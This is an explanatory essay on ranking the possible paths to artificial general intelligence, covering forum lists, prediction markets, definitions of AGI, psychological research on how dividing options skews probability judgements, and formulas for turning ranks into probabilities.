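# Ranking the paths to artificial general intelligence by probability

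## The proposed paths and what ranking them means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. People who expect AGI disagree about when it will arrive, who will build it, whether its makers will release it for anyone to use, and whether it will be built on purpose. A common way to forecast how AGI will arrive is to rank the possible paths from most to least likely, without giving a probability for any of them.

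One such list comes from LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss AI. On 14 July 2020 a member asked what the most likely ways were for AGI to emerge, and later posted seven answers of their own, "starting at the most likely". Continued progress with GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, came first, followed by self-driving cars, brain implants like those the company Neuralink develops, factory automation, metalearning (here, software that generates new AI algorithms and training environments), the walking robots of Boston Dynamics, and computer games. The list gives no numerical probabilities, but it includes a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the implant route was six to twenty years away if the number of electrodes doubled every year.

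Those seven entries are mostly technologies and industries. People more often repeat a ranking based on who builds AGI and whether they intend to. In that ranking, a company is most likely to get there first, a government programme or an open-source project is less likely to, and emergence or accident is least likely. An entry in one list can match several in the other, since a company, a government or a group of volunteers could build a descendant of GPT.

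### Five recurring paths

On the company path, a privately owned firm builds the first AGI. On the government path, a state builds it through a project that it directs rather than merely funds or buys from. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that illustrates both paths. RAND, a US research organisation, ran it six times, asking participants to advise the US President in an imagined crisis. In the scenario, participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend US$200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company asked for direct government support because its system had crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI.

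In the open-source path, artificial general intelligence comes from a project whose code or trained model anyone may use and change. For example, researchers in several countries might download a published model and publicly share improved versions until one of them reaches general intelligence.

On the emergent path, general ability arises from the interaction of many systems, none of which is general alone. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call the result a "patchwork AGI" and give the example of producing a financial report. One AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with some independence) assigns the work. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs the analysis, and the first combines the results. Together they produce a report that none of them could produce alone. If this happened across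 enough kinds of work, the network would have general ability before any single system did.

On the accidental path, a project with another aim produces AGI without its makers expecting it. *AI origin question*, a LessWrong thread started by hairyfigment (2015), lists mostly such cases, such as a program that trades shares for profit, a program that writes advertisements people will click on, and a much improved version of Apple's assistant Siri. The list was "in no precise order", so it does not rank its entries by probability.

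These five descriptions partly overlap. For example, a company that publishes its trained model fits more than one of them. Nobody can properly compare the descriptions' probabilities until they no longer overlap.

### "Most likely" and "likely"

An ordering ranks the paths from most to least likely without giving probabilities. A set of probabilities assigns a number to each path, and the numbers add up to 100% if exactly one of the paths will produce the first AGI. Anyone who has the probabilities can work out the ordering, but not the reverse, because very different sets of numbers can produce the same order.

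Two people can rank the paths in the same order but give them very different probabilities. Suppose both rank them company, government, open source, emergence, accident. One might assign 25%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 15%, and the other 90%, 6%, 2%, 1.5% and 0.5% (both sets are illustrative). The first thinks AGI will probably not come from a company, since the other four paths together have a 75% chance, while the second can nearly ignore everything except companies. Both sets assume that AGI arrives by some path. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that it never arrives would halve every number.

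A path can be the most likely of five and still be unlikely. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that binds US intelligence analysts, defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80% and "unlikely" as 20–45%. If the most likely path had a probability of 25%, an analyst following the directive would have to call it unlikely.

Most people do not talk this way. *What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) reports six studies of how lay people use the word "likely". In one of them, participants saw a chart of 100 exam questions about eight countries, from which the examiner would draw one. The United Kingdom had 25 questions, more than any other country, and 89% of participants called a question about it "likely". Canada, France, Germany and Italy had 25 questions between them, but only 40% called a question about one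 of those four "likely", although the chance was the same. Participants seem to have judged whether an outcome was "likely" more by how it ranked against the other outcomes than by its probability.

The 89% may be somewhat high for the present purpose. When the same chart showed exam scores instead of countries, 65% called the most frequent score likely, and the researchers suspect that people use the word more readily for a random draw. A contest between companies and governments is not much like a random draw. Still, the effect appeared in both versions, and other results in the series support it. People gave nearly the same range for the "likely" cost of a Norwegian road (about £87 million to £132 million) as for its "most likely" cost (£91 million to £136 million). In a study about sea levels and COVID-19 infections, participants gave average estimates of 50% and 42% for a middle interval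 with a true probability of 15%, even though they could see the distribution. A reader who learns only that the company path is "most likely" may well assume a probability of about that size.

How likely a path feels can also depend on how its alternatives are divided. In *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, Windschitl and Wells (1998) told people that they held three of the ten tickets in a raffle. In one version seven other people held one ticket each, and in the other a single person held all seven. People's numerical estimates of their own chance, which was 30% in both versions, hardly changed, but their sense of certainty, level of concern and choices did. The researchers attribute this to people comparing an outcome with its strongest competitor. If so, a company path at 30% will feel like a safer forecast when the remaining 70% is divided among many small entries, and whoever writes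 the list decides how finely to divide it.

### What people use rankings for

The LessWrong member who asked the question in 2020 wanted guidance on how to create AGI safely. The member compared this to the position of someone in 2000 who foresaw social networks and could have prepared for their misuse, so each entry in the list came with a note on safety. The note on Boston Dynamics, for instance, was that its robot Spot should be "treated more like a dog than a war/work-machine".

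Governments share this interest more urgently, because the path affects which actors they need to regulate. If a few firms are far ahead of everyone else, rules for those firms cover most of what needs regulating. If open projects are close behind, the same rules miss a model that anyone can copy. Participants in the RAND exercise faced two paths at once, and Predd and colleagues report that they wanted both a framework for dealing with the companies and a better view of AI development abroad. They disagreed about what to do about China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter the Chinese programme, while those most worried about safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. A ranking alone gives little guidance for such choices. It would put a company ahead of the Chinese state whether the odds were 51 to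 49 or 95 to 5, and few governments would act the same way in both cases.

Rankings also guide the search for warning signs, because the signs to look for depend on the path. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting where members of Congress Bill Foster and Ted Lieu discussed with national security and other experts which signs might mark a shift towards more general and autonomous systems. A state moonshot should leave traces in budgets and construction, and a company's progress should show in tests of its models. Neither kind of monitoring would help much with the emergent path, which may have no clear moment of arrival, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete together.

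Their larger concern is where safety researchers spend their effort. Most existing methods, they argue, suit a single powerful system that one institution develops, tests and corrects before release. A patchwork AGI might have no such developer, and people might not recognise it at once. They call this scenario "highly plausible", but they give no probability and do not rank it above the company path. Their argument doesn't require a higher ranking, because part of their case is that the scenario has received far less attention than its rival. Even the fourth most likely path can be the best one for another researcher to study if almost nobody is working on it. That choice depends on how probable each path is, but also on how bad it would be and how much anyone could do about it.

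### What a justified ranking needs

Justifying a ranking requires a defined outcome, a complete list of paths that don't overlap, and reasons for judging one path more probable than another.

A ranking needs a definition of AGI because the definition alone can determine the order. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, find no agreed definition. OpenAI's refers to systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and Google DeepMind's to AI at least as capable as people at "most cognitive tasks". Fletcher and Khan also discuss leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to US$100 billion in profits. By that standard, a volunteer project that sells nothing could never reach AGI first, however capable its system. Under a loose enough definition, a company has already reached AGI first. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, is among those who have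 suggested that some commercial models have reached a kind of AGI.

Stricter definitions leave open whether AGI already exists. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% on tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the systems evaluated in 2025 did not meet this standard, doing very well on tasks that depend on knowledge but badly on basic functions such as storing long-term memories. Two people can therefore both rank the company path first, one believing that a company has already built AGI and the other predicting that one will.

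An ordering can also fail because its list of paths is incomplete or because the paths overlap. The 2020 list has both problems, which is understandable in an answer to a forum question. Its author asked readers to add the possibilities it had missed. Its entries overlap because the one on self-driving proposes feeding what cars learn about the physical world into language models, and the one on brain implants proposes using neural recordings to improve language models too. If a GPT model trained partly on driving data became the first AGI, the first and second entries would both describe it, and it would be unclear what it meant to call one more likely than the other. Adding an "everything else" entry makes a list complete, at least formally. In the 2015 thread, hairyfigment considered adding one but left it out because the post was already inviting readers to supply more possibilities.

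Explaining how a path could lead to AGI is easy, but explaining why it is more likely to do so than another path is much harder. The 2020 list contains both kinds of explanation. It ranks factory automation below self-driving because factory machines deal less with people, so their makers have less reason to give them general abilities. For metalearning, its only argument is that automated design plus cheap computing might produce AGI, which doesn't explain why metalearning should rank fifth instead of second.

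The commenters on *AI origin question* came closer to a real comparison. Manfred argued that deliberate creation was the most plausible origin, because people who knew enough to make a trading program generally intelligent by mistake would know enough to make an AGI on purpose. This is a good argument because it does not depend on the details of the trading program. hairyfigment replied that the knowledge has to come from somewhere, and that someone might use it for profit before anyone could tell it was sufficient for AGI. Manfred's conclusion therefore follows if people recognise what they know before they deploy it widely, but weakens if they do not.

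The ranking also depends on how many people are trying to build AGI. In 2015 hairyfigment remarked that those working towards it "seem like kooks". *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) describes human-level AGI as a concrete target, within the next decade, for many of the largest AI organisations. That change favours the deliberate paths over the accidental one. It helps less in ranking companies against governments, because that also requires knowing what states are attempting.

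Reasons of this kind rest on assumptions. ODNI requires its analysts to state any assumption on which a judgement depends and, where they can, to name the signs that would change that judgement. The 2020 list includes such an assumption for its top entry, GPT, which ranked first on the condition that its progress continued at the pace of the time.

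## Defining the outcome and dividing the paths

A betting market on AGI needs rules for deciding the winner, and those rules have to settle questions that a casual ranking leaves open. One example is *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Its eight possible answers are five named AI developers, "another specific company", governments, and a group for universities, non-profits and independent researchers. In late November 2025, the six company answers had a combined probability of 91%, and governments had 9%.

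Those figures seem to put the company path far ahead, but that depends on what counts as AGI, whether the winner has to build it or reveal it, who gets credit for joint work, and how the market's author divided the possibilities.

### The threshold for AGI

Under the market's rules, a system is human-level AGI if, in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, it matches or beats professionals who earn up to the median salary for that job. The system does not need a body. A widespread consensus among AI researchers that AGI has arrived overrides the test.

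Others set the threshold much lower. The notes to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has been achieved* (2025) include a scale by Google DeepMind researchers on which a system reaches one level of AGI by doing at least as well as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The notes also mention an OpenAI employee who claimed in 2024 that the company had already achieved AGI, meaning a system "better than most humans at most tasks". For anyone who accepts a threshold like that, ranking companies first describes something that has already happened, so no future evidence about governments or open projects can change the ranking.

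The threshold can also be much higher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a contest run by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, which asked about AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took this to mean at most US$25 an hour, including robot bodies where the work needs them, with the systems already in use at scale. An AI as intelligent as a person that advised governments and wrote well-cited papers would not qualify if it needed too much computing power. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to get a 0.4% chance of such AI by 2043.

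That estimate dates from 2023 and concerns timing, but the steps also matter for ranking. They include a massive expansion of chip and electricity production and the invention of cheap, capable robots. Volunteers could conceivably publish a model that did 95% of remote jobs, but they could hardly build the chip factories and power stations. A state that can order power stations, or a firm that already makes robots, has an advantage that matters much more under the higher threshold than under the lower one. So a company might reach one threshold first and a government might be first to the other, several years later.

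The wording of a definition can even rule out a path altogether. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which copies a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, requires "a single unified software system" that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, among other things. A patchwork of agents from different makers is not a single system, so the emergent path cannot meet that definition, however capable the patchwork becomes. Forecasters who rank emergence last should check that they haven't just ruled it out by definition.

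The market on who reveals AGI first also has a deadline. If nobody reaches the threshold by 2030, it resolves to whoever has made the most progress towards it. The 9% for governments therefore includes both the chance that a government gets to AGI first and the chance that nobody gets there and a government is in the lead when voting closes at the end of 2029. A trader who thinks AGI is decades away is betting on who will look strongest on that date, which probably favours organisations that are already prominent.

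### First built or first revealed

The winner has to achieve human-level AGI and be the first to reveal it publicly, with demonstrations, peer-reviewed papers or other verifiable evidence. It doesn't have to release the system.

Suppose a state laboratory reaches the threshold in March and keeps quiet, a company reaches it in June and demonstrates it in July, and an open project reaches it in August and publishes at once. The government got there first, but a ranking by date of disclosure would put the company first and the open project second, and leave the government out. Companies can win customers and investors by announcing a breakthrough, and an open project has to publish its model to remain open, but a military programme has much better reasons to say nothing. Governments should therefore do worse in this market than in one on who builds AGI first, though the prices don't show how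 much worse.

A company might also keep its best system secret, perhaps to hide its progress from rivals or because it doubted the system's safety. If a rival built AGI slightly later but demonstrated it first, the rival would win the Manifold market. Such secrecy affects the ranking of individual companies more than the ranking of paths, because the rival will usually be another company. The order of paths changes only if a state or an open project demonstrates AGI while the company that built it first is still keeping it secret, which becomes more likely the longer companies hold back their best models.

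*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a slow takeoff, in which outsiders can watch AI progress continuously, from a fast one, in which capabilities jump faster than outsiders can observe. Outsiders would probably have a fair idea of who was ahead in a slow takeoff, even before an announcement, but in a fast one the first organisation to build AGI could easily be different from the first to reveal it.

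The rule is written for a single party that both achieves AGI and reveals it, so it fits the accidental path badly. A firm that does not know its product is generally intelligent cannot reveal that fact, and outside researchers might discover and reveal it instead.

### Who gets the credit

Manifold's government answer includes government-led laboratories and excludes government-funded work that a private company mainly carries out. Even if a defence ministry paid for the entire project, it would still count as the company's. This follows the usual distinction between a state that directs a project and one that only pays for it, but real projects can fall in between. For example, a ministry might set the goals, supply a secure data centre and lend some of its scientists, while the company's staff design and train the model.

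Under the market's rules, joint work counts as a win for the partner that leads the core research. If Stanford University developed AGI with Google's money, the university answer would win. If Meta bought Anthropic and Anthropic's researchers led the work, Anthropic would win. If no partner clearly leads, the win goes to the one whose answer is listed higher in the market. All six company answers are listed above the government answer, so an equal partnership between OpenAI and the US government would count as a win for OpenAI. Someone who expects AGI to come from such a partnership could therefore give the government answer a probability close to zero while expecting the state to be deeply involved.

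The RAND Forecasting Initiative used a different rule. It asked whether a national government would declare by 31 July 2026 that it, or an organisation based in or affiliated with its country, had achieved AGI. An official US statement that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have been enough. The question was about declarations rather than who would be first, but its rule reflects how people often talk about an AI race between countries, where an American company's success is also America's. If one person says that the United States will probably reach AGI first and another says that a company will, they may be predicting the same event.

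A forecaster can avoid much of this confusion by writing down a rule for assigning credit before ranking the paths. For example, the credit could go to whoever had the final say over the research on the day the system first met the threshold. Under that rule, a government that took over a company's laboratory would get the credit only if it did so before that day; otherwise the company would.

### Why the five usual paths overlap

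The usual list of paths (company, government, open source, emergence and accident) mixes together who builds AGI, how they release it, and whether they meant to build it. "Company" and "government" describe the builder, "open source" describes the release, and "accident" describes the lack of intent. "Emergence" usually means that no single organisation built the whole and that nobody intended the result, so it partly describes both the builder and the intent.

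Every event has an answer to all three questions, so it can belong under several entries in the list. The events in this table are invented.

| Event | Who builds it | How they release it | Did they mean to? | Entries that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm trains a model to write advertisements and publishes its weights; outside testers find that it is generally intelligent | Company | Open weights | No | Company, open source, accident |
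| A state laboratory builds AGI and keeps it secret | Government | No release | Yes | Government |
| Volunteers improve a company's published model until it meets the threshold | Volunteers, starting from a company's work | Open weights | Yes | Open source; company under some credit rules |
| Trading and research agents from many firms become generally capable as a network | Many firms, none in charge | Mostly closed | No | Emergence, accident, perhaps company |

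The advertising model is a problem for anyone who ranks the company path first and accident last, because it belongs to both paths. They could reasonably reply that by "accident" they meant accidents outside companies, but that would change their claim and leave very little in the accident entry, since most people who train large models work for companies.

Lists that seem to sort paths only by who builds AGI can also have overlapping entries. In *Global Superintelligence Arms Race*, Koetsier reports that the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel names four main competitors: US government interests, major US technology companies, China and its technology ecosystem, and open-source communities. The list separates the American state from American companies but puts the Chinese state and Chinese companies in one entry, so ranking China against the US companies compares a whole country with part of one.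 Open source overlaps with the other entries. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so if it built AGI and published those weights too, both China and open source would have won. The list also omits other possible builders, such as a company in France or a government in the Gulf.

Goertzel was describing a contest in a conversation and gave no probabilities, so these gaps do little to weaken his point about who would control the technology. They would matter a good deal to someone assigning percentages to the four names. The percentages could add up to more than 100% because of the overlaps, or to less because of the gaps, and a reader could not tell from the total which had happened.

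### Repairing the list

The simplest fix is to divide the paths by a single question. If that question is who builds AGI, Goertzel's list could become US companies, the US government, Chinese companies, the Chinese state, companies elsewhere, governments elsewhere, independent developers (universities, non-profits and volunteers), no single builder, and anyone else. Whether the builder publishes the model is then a separate forecast.

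Readers often want to know about both, so a forecaster can use cross-classification, which sorts every event by two or more questions at once. The numbers below are illustrative and conditional on AGI arriving. A company might keep a model closed for six months and then publish it, so the forecaster classifies AGI by its status on the day it first meets the threshold.

| Builder | Openly released | Not openly released | Total |
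|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 18% | 62% | 80% |
| Government | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Independent developers | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| No single builder, or anyone else | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Total | 26% | 74% | 100% |

People disagree about whether open source should rank above or below government, but they may only be defining "open source" differently. Using the same probabilities from the table, open source ranks above government (26% to 10%) if the term covers every open release, but below it (5% to 10%) if the term covers only open releases by independent developers. The order depends on whether the 18% for open releases by companies is included, so anyone who ranks open source has to say where that 18% belongs.

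Adding intent would double the number of cells from eight to sixteen, and few forecasters have a considered opinion about unintended open releases by governments. Forecasters can merge cells that don't affect the decision at hand. An agency that regulates the publication of models mostly needs the column for open releases, while a defence ministry might care more about the row for governments.

A complete list also needs a catch-all entry for AGI that arrives in a way the forecaster didn't list. It is best to separate this from the possibility of no AGI before the deadline, which people also put there, because a long slowdown in AI research would make only the latter more probable. Manifold's market avoids the no-AGI case by naming a winner whatever happens. Its catch-all for unlisted paths is "another specific company", which covers only companies. If agents from several firms became generally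 intelligent as a network, the closest rule would be the one for collaborations, which fits this emergent path poorly because it names the participating firm highest in the list as the winner.

The probability of a catch-all category is hard to judge. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, such as a dead battery for a car that will not start. They removed some branches, so that those causes now belonged under "all other causes". *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) reports that both novices and experts added less probability to the catch-all than the missing branches had received, and assigned the rest to the remaining named causes.

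Doctors make the same mistake. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them judged the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" 69% in total, and gave gastroenteritis an average of 16%, compared with 31% from the doctors with the short list. The researchers advise doctors to break up broad categories and to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail.

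For AGI, this suggests that forecasters who name individual companies should also name individual state programmes. If they list six companies and one entry called "other", they will probably assign "other" a lower probability than the total they would assign to its parts if listed separately.

### How the division changes people's judgements

The probability people assign to an event depends on how the possibilities are divided, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. They have offered two main explanations for it.

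Tversky and Koehler proposed the first, in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Breaking a description into named parts usually raises its total support, because the parts remind people of overlooked possibilities or make known ones more prominent. In one experiment, people gave a 58% probability that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Others judged cancer, heart attack and other natural causes separately, at 18%, 22% and 33%, for a total of 73%.

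This could affect a ranking of paths. Suppose the company path has a support of 6 and the government path a support of 2, so the company path gets 6/8, or 75%. Someone then replaces "government" with "an American state programme" and "a Chinese state programme", each with a support of 1.5. The company path falls to 6/9, or 67%, and the combined share for governments rises from 25% to 33%, although nobody has learned anything about any government.

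Redelmeier and colleagues tested the theory on 52 expert doctors at Tel Aviv University. Each doctor judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a man who had had a heart attack. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later but within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. They add up to 164% when they should add up to 100%. Medical students judged only whether the man would leave hospital alive or die there, with half of them judging each outcome, and their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The excess appears when a question names one outcome and leaves several alternatives unnamed, not whenever people are asked about a single outcome.

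For the same reason, a ranking should not combine answers from separate surveys, one about companies, one about governments and one about open projects. Each answer may be too high, and there is no reason to expect the errors to be equal.

Fox and Clemen proposed the second explanation in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They argue that people start by giving every listed event an equal probability, which they call the ignorance prior, and then adjust too little for what they know. With five events, each starts at 20%.

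In one study, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise decision-making under uncertainty, estimated how many members the society would have in five years. Half assigned probabilities to four ranges up to 1,000 and one range above it. The other half had one range up to 1,000 and four above it. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second. Giving every range the same probability would have produced 20% and 80%, so the members clearly used what they knew. But changing the ranges still more than doubled the median, even among specialists in this kind of judgement.

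Another of their experiments shows how much knowledge helps. Business students who had studied probability judged where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year, the NASDAQ in the United States and the Jakarta index in Indonesia. Each student's form divided one index into three ranges up to 4,000 and one above, and the other into one range up to 4,000 and three above. The last digit of the student's telephone number determined which index was divided which way. The students' median rating of their own knowledge of the Jakarta index was 0 out of 10. Their median probability that it would close at 4,000 or below was 25% with one range and 75% with three, exactly what they would get by giving each of the four ranges an equal share. They rated their knowledge of the NASDAQ at 7, and their median probabilities for that index were 25% and 50%.

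Most forecasters know far more about the large AI companies than about secret state programmes, and almost nothing about how general ability might emerge from a network of agents. If the stock-index result applies here, the way the paths are listed will affect their estimates for governments and emergence more than their estimates for companies. The lower half of a ranking would then be less reliable than the upper half.

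One of Fox and Clemen's tests counts against the idea that separate entries raise an event's probability only by reminding people of the possibilities it includes. They asked about the chance that a business school other than Wharton would come top of the next *Business Week* ranking. The probability people gave did not rise when a single entry listed the schools, as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school", but it did rise when each of those schools had its own entry. A forecaster can therefore list examples of companies within a single entry for the company path, which probably inflates its probability less than giving each company a separate entry.

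*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* gives a formula for much the same idea, in which the judged probability is a weighted average of a person's real support for an event and an equal share. Suppose a forecaster's considered probability for the government path is 9%, and the equal share has a weight of 40%. With three entries in the list, the forecaster will report 0.6 × 9% + 0.4 × 33.3%, or about 19%. With eight entries the result is about 10%, and with twenty about 7%. The 40% weight is invented, and the stock-index experiment suggests that it would be higher for people who know less.

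The wording of a question can suggest a division even when it lists no options. In a study by Fox and Rottenstreich, described by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, University of Chicago students judged the probability that Sunday would be the hottest day of the following week. When the question was whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day, which suggests two possibilities, the median answer was 30%. When it was whether the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday, which suggests seven, the median was 15%. Similarly, "Will a government build the first AGI?" suggests two possibilities, whereas "Who will build the first AGI?" suggests several.

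These effects are fairly reliable in direction but not in size. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies by Fox and Rottenstreich with 603 people in the United States. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, reports that most of the effects reappeared but were weaker. Of eleven estimates, seven went in the original direction but were smaller, and two could not be distinguished from zero. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that extra detail can make an event seem less likely, especially when people already have the details in mind. They attribute this to the longer description being harder to process. Asking for ranges instead of single numbers does not help much either, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*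 found partition dependence in people's upper and lower limits. Correcting a forecast by some standard amount would therefore be unwise. A better check is to put the same question to different people with differently divided lists and see how much the answers change.

### One set of odds, several rankings

Dividing a list differently can change a ranking even if every probability stays the same. Forecasting by counting scenarios is even more sensitive to the division, because the division determines the probabilities. If someone describes two scenarios in which an event happens and twenty in which it does not, counting gives the event a chance of 2/22, or 9%. If they instead describe twenty in which it happens and two in which it does not, the chance becomes 20/22, or 91%. The count reflects how much effort the writer put into each side, not how likely the event is.

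By coincidence, governments and companies also had 9% and 91% in the Manifold market in November 2025. Among companies, OpenAI (with Microsoft) had 29%, Google 24%, Anthropic 12%, Elon Musk's xAI 10%, Meta 6%, and any other company 10%. Universities and independent researchers had 0.7%, and rounding takes the total slightly above 100%. These prices are a year old, and one trader complained at the time that the market needed more liquidity, so they are more useful for arithmetic than as a current forecast.

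| How the list divides companies | Largest company entry | Governments | Rank of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for all companies | 91% | 9% | Second of three |
| Six entries, as in the market | 29% | 9% | Sixth of eight |
| Ten equal companies (hypothetical) | 9.1% | 9% | Eleventh of twelve |
| Eleven equal companies (hypothetical) | 8.3% | 9% | First of thirteen |

Between the last two rows, governments move from eleventh place to first because one more company is added, although a state programme is no more likely to succeed than before. Calling a government the favourite would now be correct for the thirteen entries, but most listeners would take it to mean that companies had fallen behind.

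The merged ranking is also less sensitive to news about individual firms. In April 2025 the same market had Google at 20%, Anthropic at 16% and Meta at 1.2%, and each moved by several points over the next seven months. Governments stayed at 9% and in sixth place, and the total for companies hardly changed.

Companies can also be divided by what they sell. In April 2026, another Manifold market gave a 67% chance that AGI would come from a firm that mainly sells access to a model through an API, which lets customers' software use the model. The question lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples. The remaining 33% covers other companies, such as Apple and Tesla, as well as every government, university and volunteer project, so treating the 67% as the probability of the company path would badly underrate companies. In the older market the three example firms have 65% between them, so the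 two sets of odds look broadly consistent, despite different deadlines and definitions of AGI.

Naming more companies therefore gives each one a smaller share of the probability and a lower rank, but the psychological experiments suggest that people will give the companies a larger total than they would have given a single entry covering all of them. A long list of firms can thus move governments up the ranking while lowering the probability that forecasters give them.

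The right division depends on what the ranking is for. If a government were slightly more likely to build the first AGI than any one of eleven equally likely firms, it would rank first in a list of individual builders, but the firms together would be about ten times more likely to build it than the government. An intelligence service that could watch only one builder would want to know which one was most likely, while a legislature deciding whether to write rules for companies would want to know the firms' combined probability.

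## What an ordering says in numbers

Suppose a forecaster has repaired the list so that exactly one of five paths will produce the first AGI, and ranks them company, government, open source, emergence, accident. Call their probabilities p1 to p5, in that order and on the assumption that AGI arrives. The ranking then amounts to this:

p1 ≥ p2 ≥ p3 ≥ p4 ≥ p5 ≥ 0, and p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 + p5 = 100%

The ≥ sign allows ties. Ruling them out would make almost no difference to the numbers below.

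### The range for each path

The company path must have a probability of at least 20%, because five numbers that are all below 20% cannot add up to 100%. It can have as much as 100%. The government path can have at most 50%, because the company path has at least as much and the two cannot total more than 100%. By the same reasoning, open source can have at most a third, emergence a quarter and accident a fifth. Each of these four paths can also have a probability of zero.

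Five extreme cases mark these limits. In one, the company path has the full 100%. In the others, the top two paths have 50% each, the top three a third each, the top four a quarter each, or all five 20% each. Any set of probabilities that fits the ordering is a weighted average of these cases. For example, giving them weights of 35%, 30%, 18%, 12% and 5% produces probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%. Regoli (1998), in *Comparative Probability Orderings*, reports the general result that every value between the lowest and the highest belongs to some set of probabilities that fits the comparisons.

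The ranges are wide because the forecaster has not said how large the differences are. *Ranking voting systems and surrogate weights* (Llamazares, 2024) describes how to find the extreme cases for many other conditions by writing the conditions as a matrix, inverting it, and scaling each column of the result to add up to 1. One set of conditions from research on voting is p1 ≥ 2 × p2 ≥ 3 × p3, and so on. Applied to the five paths, it would make a company at least twice as likely as a government, and a government at least one and a half times as likely as an open project. The minimum for companies then rises from 20% to 44%, and the maximum for governments falls from 50% to 33%. A forecaster who can give even rough ratios can therefore report much more than an order.

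### Turning ranks into single numbers

Someone who has only an ordering but needs a single number for each path could take the average of every set of probabilities that fits. This is easier than it sounds, because it equals the plain average of the five extreme cases. The company path has 100%, 50%, 33.3%, 25% and 20% in those cases, which gives an average of 45.7%. For the path in place i of a list of N, the formula is

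(1/N) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/N)

Decision analysts call the results rank-order centroid weights. They developed these weights for a different problem. Someone choosing a factory site, for example, may be able to rank cost, safety and noise by importance but not say how much each should count. *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2016) describes several rival formulas. For five items, rank-sum weights are proportional to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and rank-reciprocal weights to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. Danielson and Ekenberg's own formula, which combines those two, appears in the last column of this table.

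| Path | Range | Centroid | Rank sum | Rank reciprocal | Sum and reciprocal combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 20–100% | 45.7% | 33.3% | 43.8% | 37.9% |
| Government | 0–50% | 25.7% | 26.7% | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Open source | 0–33.3% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| Emergence | 0–25% | 9.0% | 13.3% | 10.9% | 12.3% |
| Accident | 0–20% | 4.0% | 6.7% | 8.8% | 7.6% |

All four columns use the same information, yet the company path's probability ranges from 33% to 46%. The centroid has the neatest justification, but it depends on treating every set of probabilities that fits the order as equally plausible, which the ordering doesn't support. Someone who ranks companies first may also know that they are far ahead, and then sets that give every path about 20% deserve almost no weight.

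Analysts have used simulations to look for the best formula. They generate "true" weights at random, keep only their order, and check how well each formula's weights do in place of the true ones. Danielson and Ekenberg point out that the winner depends heavily on how the true weights are generated. Choosing at random among all sets of weights that add up to 100% favors the centroid formula. If the program instead draws each weight separately and then rescales them to add up to 100%, that favors the rank-sum formula. In *A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis*, Kunsch and Ishizaka (2019) conclude that the formulas' ranking depends entirely on how the analyst defines the set of possible weights.

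The centroid also did relatively poorly against real data. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight formulas against a large sample of weights that people had given in real decisions, and the combined formula came closest on average. A rule that makes each weight 0.716 times the one before it did as well as the combined formula on three of the four measures. For five paths, it would give the company 35%. But the weights in the sample were judgements of how much criteria should matter, and there is no particular reason for the probabilities of paths to AGI to follow the same pattern.

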